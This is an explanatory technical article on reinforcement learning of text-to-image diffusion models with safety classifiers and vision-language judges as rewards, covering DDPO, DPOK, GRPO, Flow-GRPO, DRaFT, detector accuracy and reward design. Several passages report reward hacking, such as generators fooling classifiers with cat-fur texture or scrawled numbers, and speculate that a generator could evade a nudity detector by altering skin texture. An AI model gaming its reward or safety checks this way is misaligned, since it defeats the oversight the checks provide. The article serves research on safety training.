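# Safety classifiers and vision-language judges as rewards for reinforcement learning of diffusion models

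## What is a safety reward, and how does it train an image generator?

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in a few dozen small steps. At each step a neural network, the denoiser, takes the current noisy image, the step number and the prompt, and predicts a slightly cleaner image. Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download, is the best-known model of this kind and the subject of most research on safety rewards. Its developers trained it on over 2.32 billion images with English captions from LAION-5B, a collection scraped from the web. The collection's makers had labelled potentially inappropriate pictures but left them in.

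Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a particular purpose through a second, much shorter round of training, which can use reinforcement learning. The model generates images, a separate program gives each one a number called the reward, and an update to the weights makes high-reward images more likely. A safety reward includes a safety term, which falls when a detector finds the image unsafe. The detector may be NudeNet, an open-source program that locates exposed body parts; Q16, a classifier that covers several kinds of inappropriate content; or a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written question and returns a verdict or a score. The generator is trained only on the reward, so the detector's mistakes affect training as much as its correct verdicts do.

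### Why likelihood is an awkward way to ask for safety

Ordinary training of a diffusion model approximates maximum likelihood: it adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the images in the dataset become more probable given their captions. In practice the trainer takes a real image, adds noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t$, and has the denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ predict that noise from the noisy image and the caption $c$:

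$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

A low loss means that the model imitates its dataset well. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) pointed out that most people who use such a model care about something other than imitation, and gave file size as a simple example. Captions rarely mention a photograph's file size, so a prompt can't ask for a small file, but a program can measure the size instantly. Safety is similar because captions rarely say that a picture contains nothing offensive, and the wording of a prompt is a poor guide to whether the generated picture will be acceptable.

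In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) built Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce unsafe images, which many later studies use for testing. They chose 26 keywords and phrases for seven kinds of content (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity), searched an online gallery of Stable Diffusion images, and collected the user-written prompts behind up to 250 images per keyword. An automatic rating of the text found only 1.5% of the prompts toxic. Yet when they generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, at least one of two classifiers, Q16 and NudeNet, flagged 39% of the images as inappropriate, ranging from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. The 39% is somewhat inflated because Q16 also flags harmless images, with a false positive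 rate that Schramowski and colleagues estimate at roughly 9%.

A developer could keep the likelihood objective and clean the dataset instead. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered sexual material out of its training data, and Schramowski and colleagues found that the association of certain nationalities with nudity was weaker but still present. The likelihood objective can raise the probability of the images in a dataset, but it has no term for images that should never appear. Such a term is hard to add directly because the probability that the model generates a particular picture $x_0$ is an integral over every noisy path that could have led to it, and nobody can compute that integral exactly for a model of this size.

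Reward-weighted regression is an intermediate method. The model generates images, the trainer scores them, and the ordinary denoising loss is applied with weights proportional to $\exp(\beta r)$, where $r$ is the reward. Alternatively, the trainer drops every image that scores below a threshold. For safety, this amounts to generating images, discarding the unsafe ones and training on the rest. The weights are never negative, so the loss doesn't push the model away from unsafe images. Black and colleagues also note that the denoising loss is only a bound on the likelihood, so the method lacks a proper theoretical justification. In their tests on file size and predicted beauty, it performed clearly worse than the approach described next.

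### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Black and colleagues, and independently Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, got around the intractable probability by looking at the denoising steps one at a time. Both groups extended earlier work by Fan and Lee, who had trained a diffusion model with the verdicts of a network that tells generated images from real ones. The framework is a Markov decision process, the standard description in reinforcement learning of a system that is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward. Number the steps backwards, so that $x_T$ is pure noise and $x_0$ the finished picture. Then:

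- The state is $(c,t,x_t)$: the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image.
- The action is the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$.
- The policy, meaning the rule that assigns a probability to each action, is a Gaussian, $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal{N}(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\,\sigma_t^2 I)$. The denoiser supplies the mean $\mu_\theta$ and the sampling procedure fixes the variance $\sigma_t^2$.
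- The transition is trivial, since the chosen image simply becomes the next state.
- The reward is $r(x_0,c)$ at the last step and zero at all earlier ones.

The policy line matters most here because the probability of a whole picture is impractical to compute, while the probability of a single step is a Gaussian density that a computer can evaluate exactly and quickly. The fresh noise added at each step also lets one prompt produce many different pictures to compare during training.

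The drawback is that the reward arrives only after the image is finished. Black and colleagues used 50 denoising steps, so a nudity detector in their set-up would return one result for all 50 steps, without showing which of them produced the nudity.

### From a score to a change in the weights

The quantity to maximise is the average reward over prompts and over the paths that the model takes from noise to picture:

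$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{x_{0:T}\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\left[r(x_0,c)\right]$$

To improve it one needs its gradient with respect to the weights. The weights do not occur inside $r$, which is just whatever the detector returns for a given picture. They occur in the distribution of the paths. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$ turns the gradient of that distribution back into an average that one can estimate by drawing samples:

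$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_c\int r(x_0,c)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,dx_{0:T}=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\right]$$

The probability of a path is the probability of its starting noise times the probability of each step. The logarithm makes this product a sum, and the starting noise drops out because it does not depend on the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

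This is the REINFORCE form of the policy gradient. It uses the reward only as a multiplier and does not need the reward's derivative, so the detector can be a black box.

Each denoising step samples from a Gaussian, so the log-probability of one step is $-\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\rVert^2/2\sigma_t^2$ plus a constant. Raising it moves the denoiser's mean $\mu_\theta$ towards $x_{t-1}$, the image that the sampler drew at that step. If the finished image scored well, the update makes all the random deviations along its path slightly more likely. A negative multiplier moves the model away from them.

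Raw rewards rarely make good multipliers. If safe pictures get a reward of 1 and unsafe ones get 0, the unsafe pictures contribute nothing to the gradient estimate. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline that depends only on the prompt, such as the average reward for that prompt. The difference is called the advantage. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the gradient estimate on average, because $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$ has mean zero, but it makes the estimate much less noisy and gives below-average pictures a negative multiplier. Black and colleagues kept a running mean and standard deviation of the reward for each prompt, then subtracted the mean from each reward and divided by the standard deviation.

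### The importance ratio, clipping and the KL penalty

The formula above holds only for pictures that the current weights produced. After one update the whole batch is out of date, and drawing a new one is expensive. Black and colleagues therefore gave their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), a variant that corrects for the mismatch with an importance ratio:

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_t(\theta)}{\pi_t(\theta_{\text{old}})}$$

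Here $\pi_t(\theta)$ is short for $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$, the probability density that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the step, and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the weights that generated the pictures. If the updated model is twice as likely as the old one to take a given step, that step counts double. DDPO generated 256 pictures per round and used 64 for each of four updates, which worked slightly better than a single update from all 256. At the first update of a round, the two sets of weights are still the same, so the ratio is exactly 1. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that the ratio stays at 1 if every update uses fresh pictures, so the clipping described below has no effect.

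The correction becomes unreliable once the two models drift apart. DDPO limits the drift with clipping, a device from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). For advantage $A$, each step contributes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

When $A$ is positive, training makes the step more likely and $\rho_t$ rises. Once $\rho_t$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, the expression is constant, so making the step even more likely brings no further gain in this round. When $A$ is negative, training lowers $\rho_t$, and the expression is constant below $1-\varepsilon$. Black and colleagues had to set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001, far smaller than is usual in reinforcement learning.

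Clipping restrains each round but not the sum of many rounds. Over a long run the model can still wander far from the original and lose its ability to draw. Fan and colleagues addressed this in their method, DPOK, with a KL penalty, which charges the model for differences between its output distribution and that of the pre-trained model. (KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) Ideally one would compare the distributions of finished pictures, but those are the intractable integrals again. Fan and colleagues proved that the divergence between finished pictures is at most the sum of the divergences at the individual steps:

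$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_0\mid c)\big)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)\Big]$$

For two Gaussians with the same variance, each term on the right is $\lVert\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{pre}}\rVert^2/2\sigma_t^2$, the scaled squared distance between the two denoisers' predictions. DPOK maximises the reward minus a multiple of this sum, and leaves one term out of the exact gradient to save computation. Because the sum is only an upper bound, a small penalty guarantees that the pictures have changed little, but a large one can arise even if the finished pictures look much the same.

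In 2023 it was unclear how much the penalty helped. Black and colleagues trained without one, inspected the samples and chose the last checkpoint before the images deteriorated. They also compared their method, DDPO, with DPOK on the four prompts from the DPOK paper, using a model of human preferences as the reward, and DDPO did better on all four. But they took DPOK's figures from its paper and used their own training settings for DDPO, so the comparison is weak evidence about the penalty's effect. For one of the prompts, "four wolves in the park", a second measure of image quality began to fall within 25,000 reward queries.

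The penalty keeps the model being trained close to the unsafe reference model. This protects image quality on harmless prompts, but when a prompt usually leads to gore, the training is meant to move the model away from the reference, so the penalty works against the safety reward.

### GRPO and the group advantage

Where should the baseline come from? PPO normally trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that a critic is typically as large as the model in training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models, does away with it. For each prompt the model produces a group of $G$ outputs, and the group supplies its own baseline. In the image case, with pictures $i=1,\dots,G$ and rewards $r_i$, the advantage is

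$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and the objective combines it with the ratio, the clipping and the KL penalty, averaged over pictures and steps:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t^i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t^i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

The advantage is the same for every denoising step of an image, so each step receives equal credit or blame, whether or not it affected the result. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points this out.

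Suppose a model generates eight pictures for one prompt, and one is safe (reward 1) while seven are unsafe (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.125, and the standard deviation, dividing by eight, is $\sqrt{0.125\times0.875}\approx0.331$. The safe picture gets an advantage of $0.875/0.331\approx+2.65$, and each unsafe one gets $-0.125/0.331\approx-0.38$. (Code that divides by seven instead gives +2.47 and −0.35.) The update makes the steps that produced the safe picture much more likely and the steps that produced each unsafe picture slightly less likely. With four safe and four unsafe pictures, all the advantages are +1 or −1. Late in training, when seven pictures are safe and one is unsafe, the unsafe picture gets −2.65 and each safe one gets +0.38. The rarer outcome always gets the larger weight per picture, which suits a safety goal fairly well.

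If all eight pictures are unsafe, every reward equals the mean, so the numerators and the standard deviation are all zero. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, which makes all eight advantages zero. The group that most needs correcting therefore gives no reward signal. If the objective includes a KL penalty, that penalty is the only active term for this prompt, and it pulls towards the original model. Eight safe pictures also give no reward signal, but that is harmless.

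Some prompts are likely to produce groups in which every image is unsafe. Schramowski and colleagues estimated that, among 25 I2P prompts, we should expect at least one for which 96% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images are inappropriate. For such a prompt, the chance that all eight images in a group are unsafe is $0.96^8$, or about 72%. With 24 images per group, the chance falls to about 38%, but the model must generate three times as many images.

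Black and colleagues met the same problem in a harmless setting. Their pre-trained model never produced "a dolphin riding a bike", and they remark that results on this prompt would probably never have improved if they had trained on it alone. They improved because training covered many prompts at once and the skill carried over from the others. Safety training may benefit from the same transfer, which is a reason to mix prompts that are nearly always unsafe with prompts that are only sometimes unsafe. DDPO's running averages also help a little. If a prompt produced some safe pictures in earlier rounds, an all-unsafe batch falls below that prompt's running mean and still gets a negative advantage, which the group formula cannot provide. Work on language models leaves out uniform groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, trains only on groups with at least one correct and one incorrect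 answer, which saves computation but doesn't help with the hard prompts.

Another option is to use the detector's confidence as the reward, because eight unsafe pictures will seldom get identical confidences. Dividing by the standard deviation then creates a different problem. Suppose seven pictures score 0.01 for safety and the eighth scores 0.02. All eight are plainly unsafe, but the advantages are the same as before, +2.65 for the eighth picture and −0.38 for each of the others. The formula discards the scale of the differences, so a group whose scores differ only by detector noise changes the weights as much as one that contains a safe picture.

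### Adding randomness to flow-matching models

Many newer image generators use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. During training, the noisy image is a straight-line mixture of a real image $x_0$ and noise $x_1$, given by $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$, and the network $v_\theta$ learns the velocity $x_1-x_0$ along that line. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise at $t=1$ and solves the ordinary differential equation $dx_t=v_\theta\,dt$ back to $t=0$. The starting noise is the only source of randomness. This is a problem for the training described above, because a deterministic step has no Gaussian probability to put into the importance ratio and leaves little variety to explore.

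Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this without retraining the base model. They add noise of strength $\sigma_t$ at every step and adjust the drift so that the distribution of images at each moment $t$ stays what it was. The adjustment comes from the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability density $p_t$ moves under drift and noise. The noise spreads the density out, and an extra drift along $\nabla\log p_t$, the direction in which the density rises, can cancel the spreading exactly. Run in the denoising direction, the result is

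$$dx_t=\Big[v_t(x_t)-\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t(x_t)\Big]dt+\sigma_t\,dw$$

where $dw$ is the random increment. This looks as if it needs a second network to estimate $\nabla\log p_t$. For straight-line mixtures, however, the velocity already determines it, as $\nabla\log p_t(x)=-\frac{x}{t}-\frac{1-t}{t}v_t(x)$, and substitution gives

$$dx_t=\Big[v_t(x_t)+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)\,v_t(x_t)\big)\Big]dt+\sigma_t\,dw$$

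Each finite step of this equation is also a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so the ratio, the clipping and the KL penalty apply unchanged. The penalty is again a multiple of the squared distance between the two networks' predictions.

Liu and colleagues tested different amounts of noise by setting $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ and varying $a$. At 0.1, the reward rose slowly because the pictures varied too little. A value of 0.7 worked best, and raising it to 1.0 brought no further gain. With still more noise, the pictures broke down, every reward was zero and training failed. This is the same zero-signal case that a hard prompt can cause, but here the cause was a bad noise setting. *DanceGRPO* (2025), which appeared in the same month, covers diffusion and flow models with a similar conversion, and both papers claim to be the first of their kind. A later survey, *Advances in GRPO for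 Generation Models* (2026), credits Flow-GRPO as the first and describes rapid growth in follow-up work since mid-2025. One example is *OP-GRPO* (2026), which uses the importance ratio to learn from pictures generated by a different version of the model.

Flow-GRPO drew 24 pictures per prompt. To save time, it used 10 denoising steps during training and the full 40 only for testing, which made training more than four times as fast with no loss of final reward. The 10-step pictures show colour drift and blurred detail, but Liu and colleagues argue that this does not matter because training depends only on how pictures from the same prompt compare. Their argument is convincing for the rewards they used, but they did not try a safety detector. A detector trained on ordinary photographs may well misjudge blurred skin or smeared red paint, which would make the comparison wrong too.

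Their experiments are also the clearest evidence on the KL penalty. One task rewarded Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for getting the number, colour and position of objects right, as judged by an object detector. This is similar to a safety reward, except that detections earn points instead of losing them. Accuracy on the task's benchmark, GenEval, rose from 63% to 95% both with and without the penalty. An automatic rating of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it. When the reward was a model of human preferences, removing the penalty preserved quality but reduced variety, and different starting noise led to nearly identical pictures. Black and colleagues had cited a suggestion from work on language models that a KL penalty may be equivalent to stopping training early. Liu and colleagues found otherwise, since runs with the penalty took longer to reach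 the same reward but produced better pictures. They also report that the penalty did not prevent every case of reward hacking, in which the score rises while the pictures get worse.

### Differentiating through the detector

A policy gradient uses very little of what a detector could tell the generator. If the detector is a neural network with open weights, one can compute how its score would change with every pixel, and follow that derivative back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, did this with a method they call DRaFT. It treats the whole sampling process as one long function and computes

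$$\nabla_\theta\, r\big(\mathrm{sample}(\theta,c,x_T),\,c\big)$$

Fan and colleagues considered this approach but rejected it because it needs a great deal of memory and can become numerically unstable. Clark and colleagues reduced memory use by recomputing intermediate results when needed and by training only a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). They found that the gradients grew explosively as they passed back through more steps. Differentiating through only the last few denoising steps took less computation and worked better, and using the final step alone was the most computationally efficient. Training on the final step also changes the earlier steps, because they use the same weights.

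With a predictor of beauty as the reward, DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. A reward of 1 or 0 shows only whether a picture passed, while a derivative also shows which changes to the pixels would have helped, even when all eight pictures in a group are unsafe. This mostly removes the zero-signal case, unless the detector is so confident that its score hardly responds to small changes in the picture.

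In one demonstration close to safety training, Clark and colleagues used OWL-ViT, a detector that finds objects from a text description. They trained the generator on the prompt "a farmer market" to minimise the detection scores and box areas for "a person" and "people". Most pictures had people in the background before training, and all of them showed only vegetables afterwards. They give example pictures as evidence, but no count by an independent detector.

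The policy gradient can use any judgment that can be expressed as a number, including a yes-or-no label, the combined output of several detectors, the result from a commercial service that returns only a verdict, a human rating, or a vision-language model's written answer. Black and colleagues, for example, had the vision-language model LLaVA describe each picture and used the similarity between the description and the prompt as the reward.

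Backpropagation needs the detector's weights, and every operation from pixels to score must be smooth. Q16 is a good candidate because it is a classifier on top of CLIP, a network that converts images and texts into comparable lists of numbers. The beauty predictor in Clark and colleagues' experiments has the same design. NudeNet's confidence scores would work in principle, but its usual output, a list of the body parts that score above some threshold, would not. A written verdict would not work either, because choosing a word is a discrete step, but if the judge's weights are open, one could use the probability of the word "yes" instead.

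The extra information has a drawback, because the derivative points toward any change that lowers the detector's score, and removing the unsafe content is only one such change. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this deliberately by training a generator to draw mice that an image classifier would label as cats. The pictures kept the shape of the mouse but took on the texture of cat fur. If a nudity detector relied on texture in a similar way, a generator trained against it could learn to change the look of skin while leaving the body uncovered. Policy-gradient training also exploits such weaknesses, through trial and error. When Black and colleagues used LLaVA to reward pictures for showing the right number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number in the picture, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

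### CLIP score and FID

A model that draws only grey squares would pass any nudity detector, so studies of safety rewards also report whether the model can still generate useful images, commonly using two measures.

The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP's developers trained it on pairs of images and captions to turn each image or text into a list of numbers, with the lists for a matching image and text close together. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A higher score means a closer match, and some papers multiply it by 100. Schramowski and colleagues instead report a distance, for which lower is better. If a prompt asks for a naked person, a faithful picture is unsafe and successful safety training should lower the score, so a drop is clearly a loss only on harmless prompts.

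The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. An older image classifier, Inception, converts every image into a list of features. One then summarises each set by its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ and computes

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is closer. FID describes a set and gives no score to a single picture, so it serves for testing and not as an ordinary reward. It can also disagree with people. When Schramowski and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion away from unsafe content at their strongest setting, FID worsened from 14.43 to 18.76, while the raters in their study judged the steered pictures equal or better in about 64% of cases. Ties count in favour of the steered pictures in that figure, so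 it does not establish a preference for them, but it does suggest that a rise of four points in FID can be hard to see.

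## What do image-safety classifiers measure, and how does their output become a reward?

Most detectors now used as safety rewards predate the practice of training generators against them. People built them to clean web datasets or block finished images, and their definitions of unsafe content differ.

### The main detectors

NudeNet detects only nudity and has no labels for blood or hate symbols. For each body part it finds, it returns a label such as "exposed breast", a position and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the user decides which labels count. *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) counts exposed buttocks, breasts, genitals, anus, armpits and bellies, so a swimmer in a bikini could be unsafe by its standard. NudeNet was trained on real images. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of eight image-safety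 detectors, describes the NudeNet model it tested as a classifier trained from scratch on 160,000 labelled images. This appears to be a separate model from the body-part detector, so the paper's accuracy figures for NudeNet are only a rough guide to the errors of a reward based on that detector.

Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker runs on the finished picture. It converts the picture into a CLIP embedding and computes the cosine similarity with a stored embedding for each concept on a fixed list, which includes "nude", "sex" and "porn". If any similarity exceeds that concept's threshold, the checker blocks the picture. Han, Mohamed and Li (2024) count 17 concepts in *ShieldDiff*, while Qu and colleagues count 20. The public code has 17 concepts plus three that only make the thresholds stricter, which probably explains the difference. Qu and colleagues list no training set for the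 checker beyond CLIP itself, and they say it covers only sexual content.

Han and colleagues also used NudeNet to measure how much nudity the checker removed. The removal rate was 93% on a list of explicit prompts, 82% on the sexual prompts in I2P and only 58% on DiffusionDB, a large collection of user-written prompts. Errors by NudeNet may explain some of the shortfall. In a separate test, Han and colleagues manually inspected the few pictures from their own model that NudeNet had flagged, and all were false alarms.

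The LAION NSFW ("not safe for work") detector is a single linear layer on top of CLIP that outputs one score for the whole picture. LAION, the organisation that assembled Stable Diffusion's training data, trained it on a subset of LAION-400M, an earlier web collection. It detects sexual content and, much less reliably, harassment. It has mainly been used to clean datasets. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 used it to filter their training images, although Han and colleagues note that the resulting model can still produce sexual pictures.

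Q16 covers the widest range of harms among the older detectors. Its name refers to question 16 of a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks about offensive content. The developers took a set of real images that people had rated as morally good or bad and used it to learn two "soft prompts", $p_+$ and $p_-$. These are lists of numbers in CLIP's text-embedding space that need not correspond to any words. For a picture $x$ with CLIP embedding $E(x)$, the confidence that it is inappropriate is

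$$f_{\text{Q16}}(x)=\frac{e^{\cos(E(x),\,p_-)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(E(x),\,p_-)/\tau}+e^{\cos(E(x),\,p_+)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the confidence changes. The "morally negative" images in the training set show things like harm, inequality and degradation. Qu and colleagues matched these to nine categories, including violence, hate, self-harm and shocking content, but not sexual content. Wu and colleagues' measurements fit this. Q16's average confidence was 0.26 on the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew for sexual prompts, against 0.52 for shocking prompts. Many studies therefore pair Q16 with NudeNet and count a picture as unsafe if either one flags it.

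The Multi-Headed Safety Classifier (MHSC) often serves as a second check. It too consists of simple layers on top of CLIP, but its roughly 800 training images all came from image generators.

Companies also sell moderation as a service. Google's SafeSearch rates a picture for adult, spoof, medical, violent and racy content, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The Microsoft service that Qu and colleagues describe covers adult and racy content. Tencent, Huawei and OpenAI have similar products. The vendors do not publish their training data, and they may update a model during an experiment, which would change the reward without warning.

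### Accuracy on real and AI-generated pictures

Qu and colleagues built their benchmark by searching for 158 unsafe keywords in LAION-5B, for real images, and in Lexica, a gallery of pictures made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Three of the researchers labelled 12,932 pictures according to OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E, which lists 11 categories of unsafe content. They discarded unclear cases, which left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe pictures. The annotators agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), so even an excellent detector would not match all the labels.

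The benchmark reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe pictures the detector flags). A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Category | F1, real images | F1, AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | Sexual | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION NSFW detector | Sexual | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Sexual | 0.650 | 0.596 |
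| MHSC | Sexual | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| Q16 | Violence | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| Q16 | Hate | 0.641 | 0.336 |
| Q16 | Shocking | 0.630 | 0.836 |

The three nudity detectors did worse on AI-generated pictures, while MHSC, which learned from such pictures, did better. Q16 did much worse on hate and much better on shocking content. F1 also depends on how common unsafe pictures are in the test set, and they were more common in the Lexica half (44% against 36%), so small differences between the columns mean little. Q16 and NudeNet together reached 0.665 over the categories they cover. GPT-4V, a general vision-language model from OpenAI, had the best overall score, 0.709, but it cost about $20 and took 50 minutes to classify 1,000 pictures. At that rate, scoring alone would cost about $500 and take 21 hours for 100 rounds of the size that Black and colleagues used.

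When Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified pictures by content, two kinds of AI-generated picture stood out: nudity or violence in an artistic style, and several small pictures arranged in a grid. To test this, they took real unsafe images that the detectors had classified correctly and used Stable Diffusion to give them an increasingly strong oil-painting style. They also repeated the images in grids. NudeNet, the LAION detector and Q16 generally made more mistakes as the style became stronger or the grid larger. The test was small, with 17 original images and 153 variations left after the researchers removed edits that had changed the content. It also relied on a debatable rule that a painted nude is unsafe if a photograph of the same scene would be. Without that rule, some of the detectors' mistakes would count as correct classifications.

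These figures are for 2024 detectors and for pictures mostly from early versions of Stable Diffusion. Qu and colleagues also fine-tuned the open vision-language model LLaVA on their own data, and it averaged 0.836 on five outside datasets, about the same as GPT-4V. A developer can therefore get a better reward than NudeNet or Q16 provides, but it takes more computation per picture. The older detectors are still used, including in work from 2026.

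### From detector output to reward

Let $s$ be a detector's score for a picture, from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). The simplest reward is 1 if $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The alternative is to use the score directly, with $r=1-s$.

Suppose a model draws four pictures for one prompt, and the detector scores them 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, all four get a reward of 0, so the group gives no reward signal. The continuous rewards, one minus each score, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, which give GRPO advantages of about −1.03, −0.65, +0.09 and +1.59. Training then favours whatever made the fourth picture score lower. If the scores later fall to 0.80, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, the average continuous reward rises from 0.19 to 0.31, but the thresholded reward stays at 0 until a picture scores below 0.5. Below the threshold, scores of 0.49 and 0.01 earn the same reward,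 so the model has no incentive to move away from the borderline.

The continuous score is better for learning only if lower confidence means a safer picture. A detector's confidence indicates how likely it is that a breast is visible, not how much of the body is uncovered. If the confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the diffusion model may have added clothing, or it may have made the picture blurrier or more like a painting. A thresholded reward doesn't change until the confidence crosses the threshold.

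In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Han and Lee trained a small network to imitate slower detectors on unfinished pictures. Its loss has one term for the yes-or-no verdict at a threshold of 0.5 and another for the exact score. A vision-language model can give a continuous score even when the question has only two answers. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with image defects rather than safety, asks a model whether the picture contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability of "no", relative to "yes", as the reward.

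NudeNet gives a separate confidence for each body part, so we must also combine these into one score. The table below compares four ways of doing this for three made-up pictures. The weights in the last column are also made up: 1 for genitals, 0.6 for breasts, and 0.1 for bellies and armpits. In every column, a higher number means a less safe picture.

| Picture | Detections | Any part above 0.5 | Maximum | Plain sum | Weighted sum |
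|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Breasts 0.8, belly 0.7, armpits 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.61 |
| B | Genitals 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| C | Armpits 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

The first rule treats all three pictures alike, even though C could be a person in a vest. The plain sum gives A more than twice B's score because NudeNet has more labels for the parts that A shows. The maximum ranks B as the worst, as most people would, but it gives little reward for partial progress. If the model covers the breasts in A, the maximum falls only from 0.8 to 0.7, because the belly is still visible. The weighted sum falls from 0.61 to 0.13 for the same change, but someone has to choose the weights by judging which kinds of exposure matter.

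Han and colleagues trained with a weighted sum, in which each class's weight depends on how much nudity it reveals. They evaluated with the other three rules: the share of pictures with no unsafe class, the sum of the confidences, and the CLIP score multiplied by one minus the highest confidence. A method's ranking can change with the rule. On the sexual prompts in I2P, three of the five rival methods beat theirs or came within about two percentage points of it on the share of pictures with no unsafe class, but theirs ranked first on the measure that includes the CLIP score.

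To cover more than nudity, one can blend two detectors. Han and Lee combine NudeNet with OpenAI's moderation service:

$$s=\lambda\,s_{\text{nude}}+(1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{mod}}$$

A weighted average like this can hide a high score from one detector. Suppose the weights are equal and a gory picture scores 0.9 with the moderation service and 0 with NudeNet, because nobody in it is undressed. The average is 0.45, which counts as safe at a threshold of 0.5. The larger of the two scores, 0.9, would count as unsafe. Averaging does less harm when the score is used as a continuous reward, because removing the gore still lowers the score, though by only half as much as if the moderation service were the only detector.

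### Why errors do more damage in a reward than in a filter

A filter does not change the generator. Suppose a detector misses 10% of unsafe pictures and never flags a safe one. For one of the worst I2P prompts, where 96 of 100 pictures are unsafe, the filter would block about 86 pictures and let through the 4 safe ones and about 10 unsafe ones.

Now suppose the same detector supplies the reward. The 4 safe pictures and the 10 missed ones all earn full marks, so training makes both kinds more likely. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal result of training is

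$$p^*(x\mid c)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$$

so pictures with equal rewards keep their original proportions. If the penalty is weak and training goes as far as it can, nearly every picture passes the detector, and $9.6/13.6$, or about 71%, are unsafe. This is an improvement on 96%, but the filter would have shown only 10 unsafe pictures for every 100 requests. The difference arises because a filter can return nothing, whereas the trained generator always returns a picture, and most of the pictures that pass on this prompt are the detector's mistakes. The problem is much smaller on easy prompts. If only 10 of 100 pictures are unsafe, the same calculation gives about 1% unsafe after training, roughly what the filter would let through.

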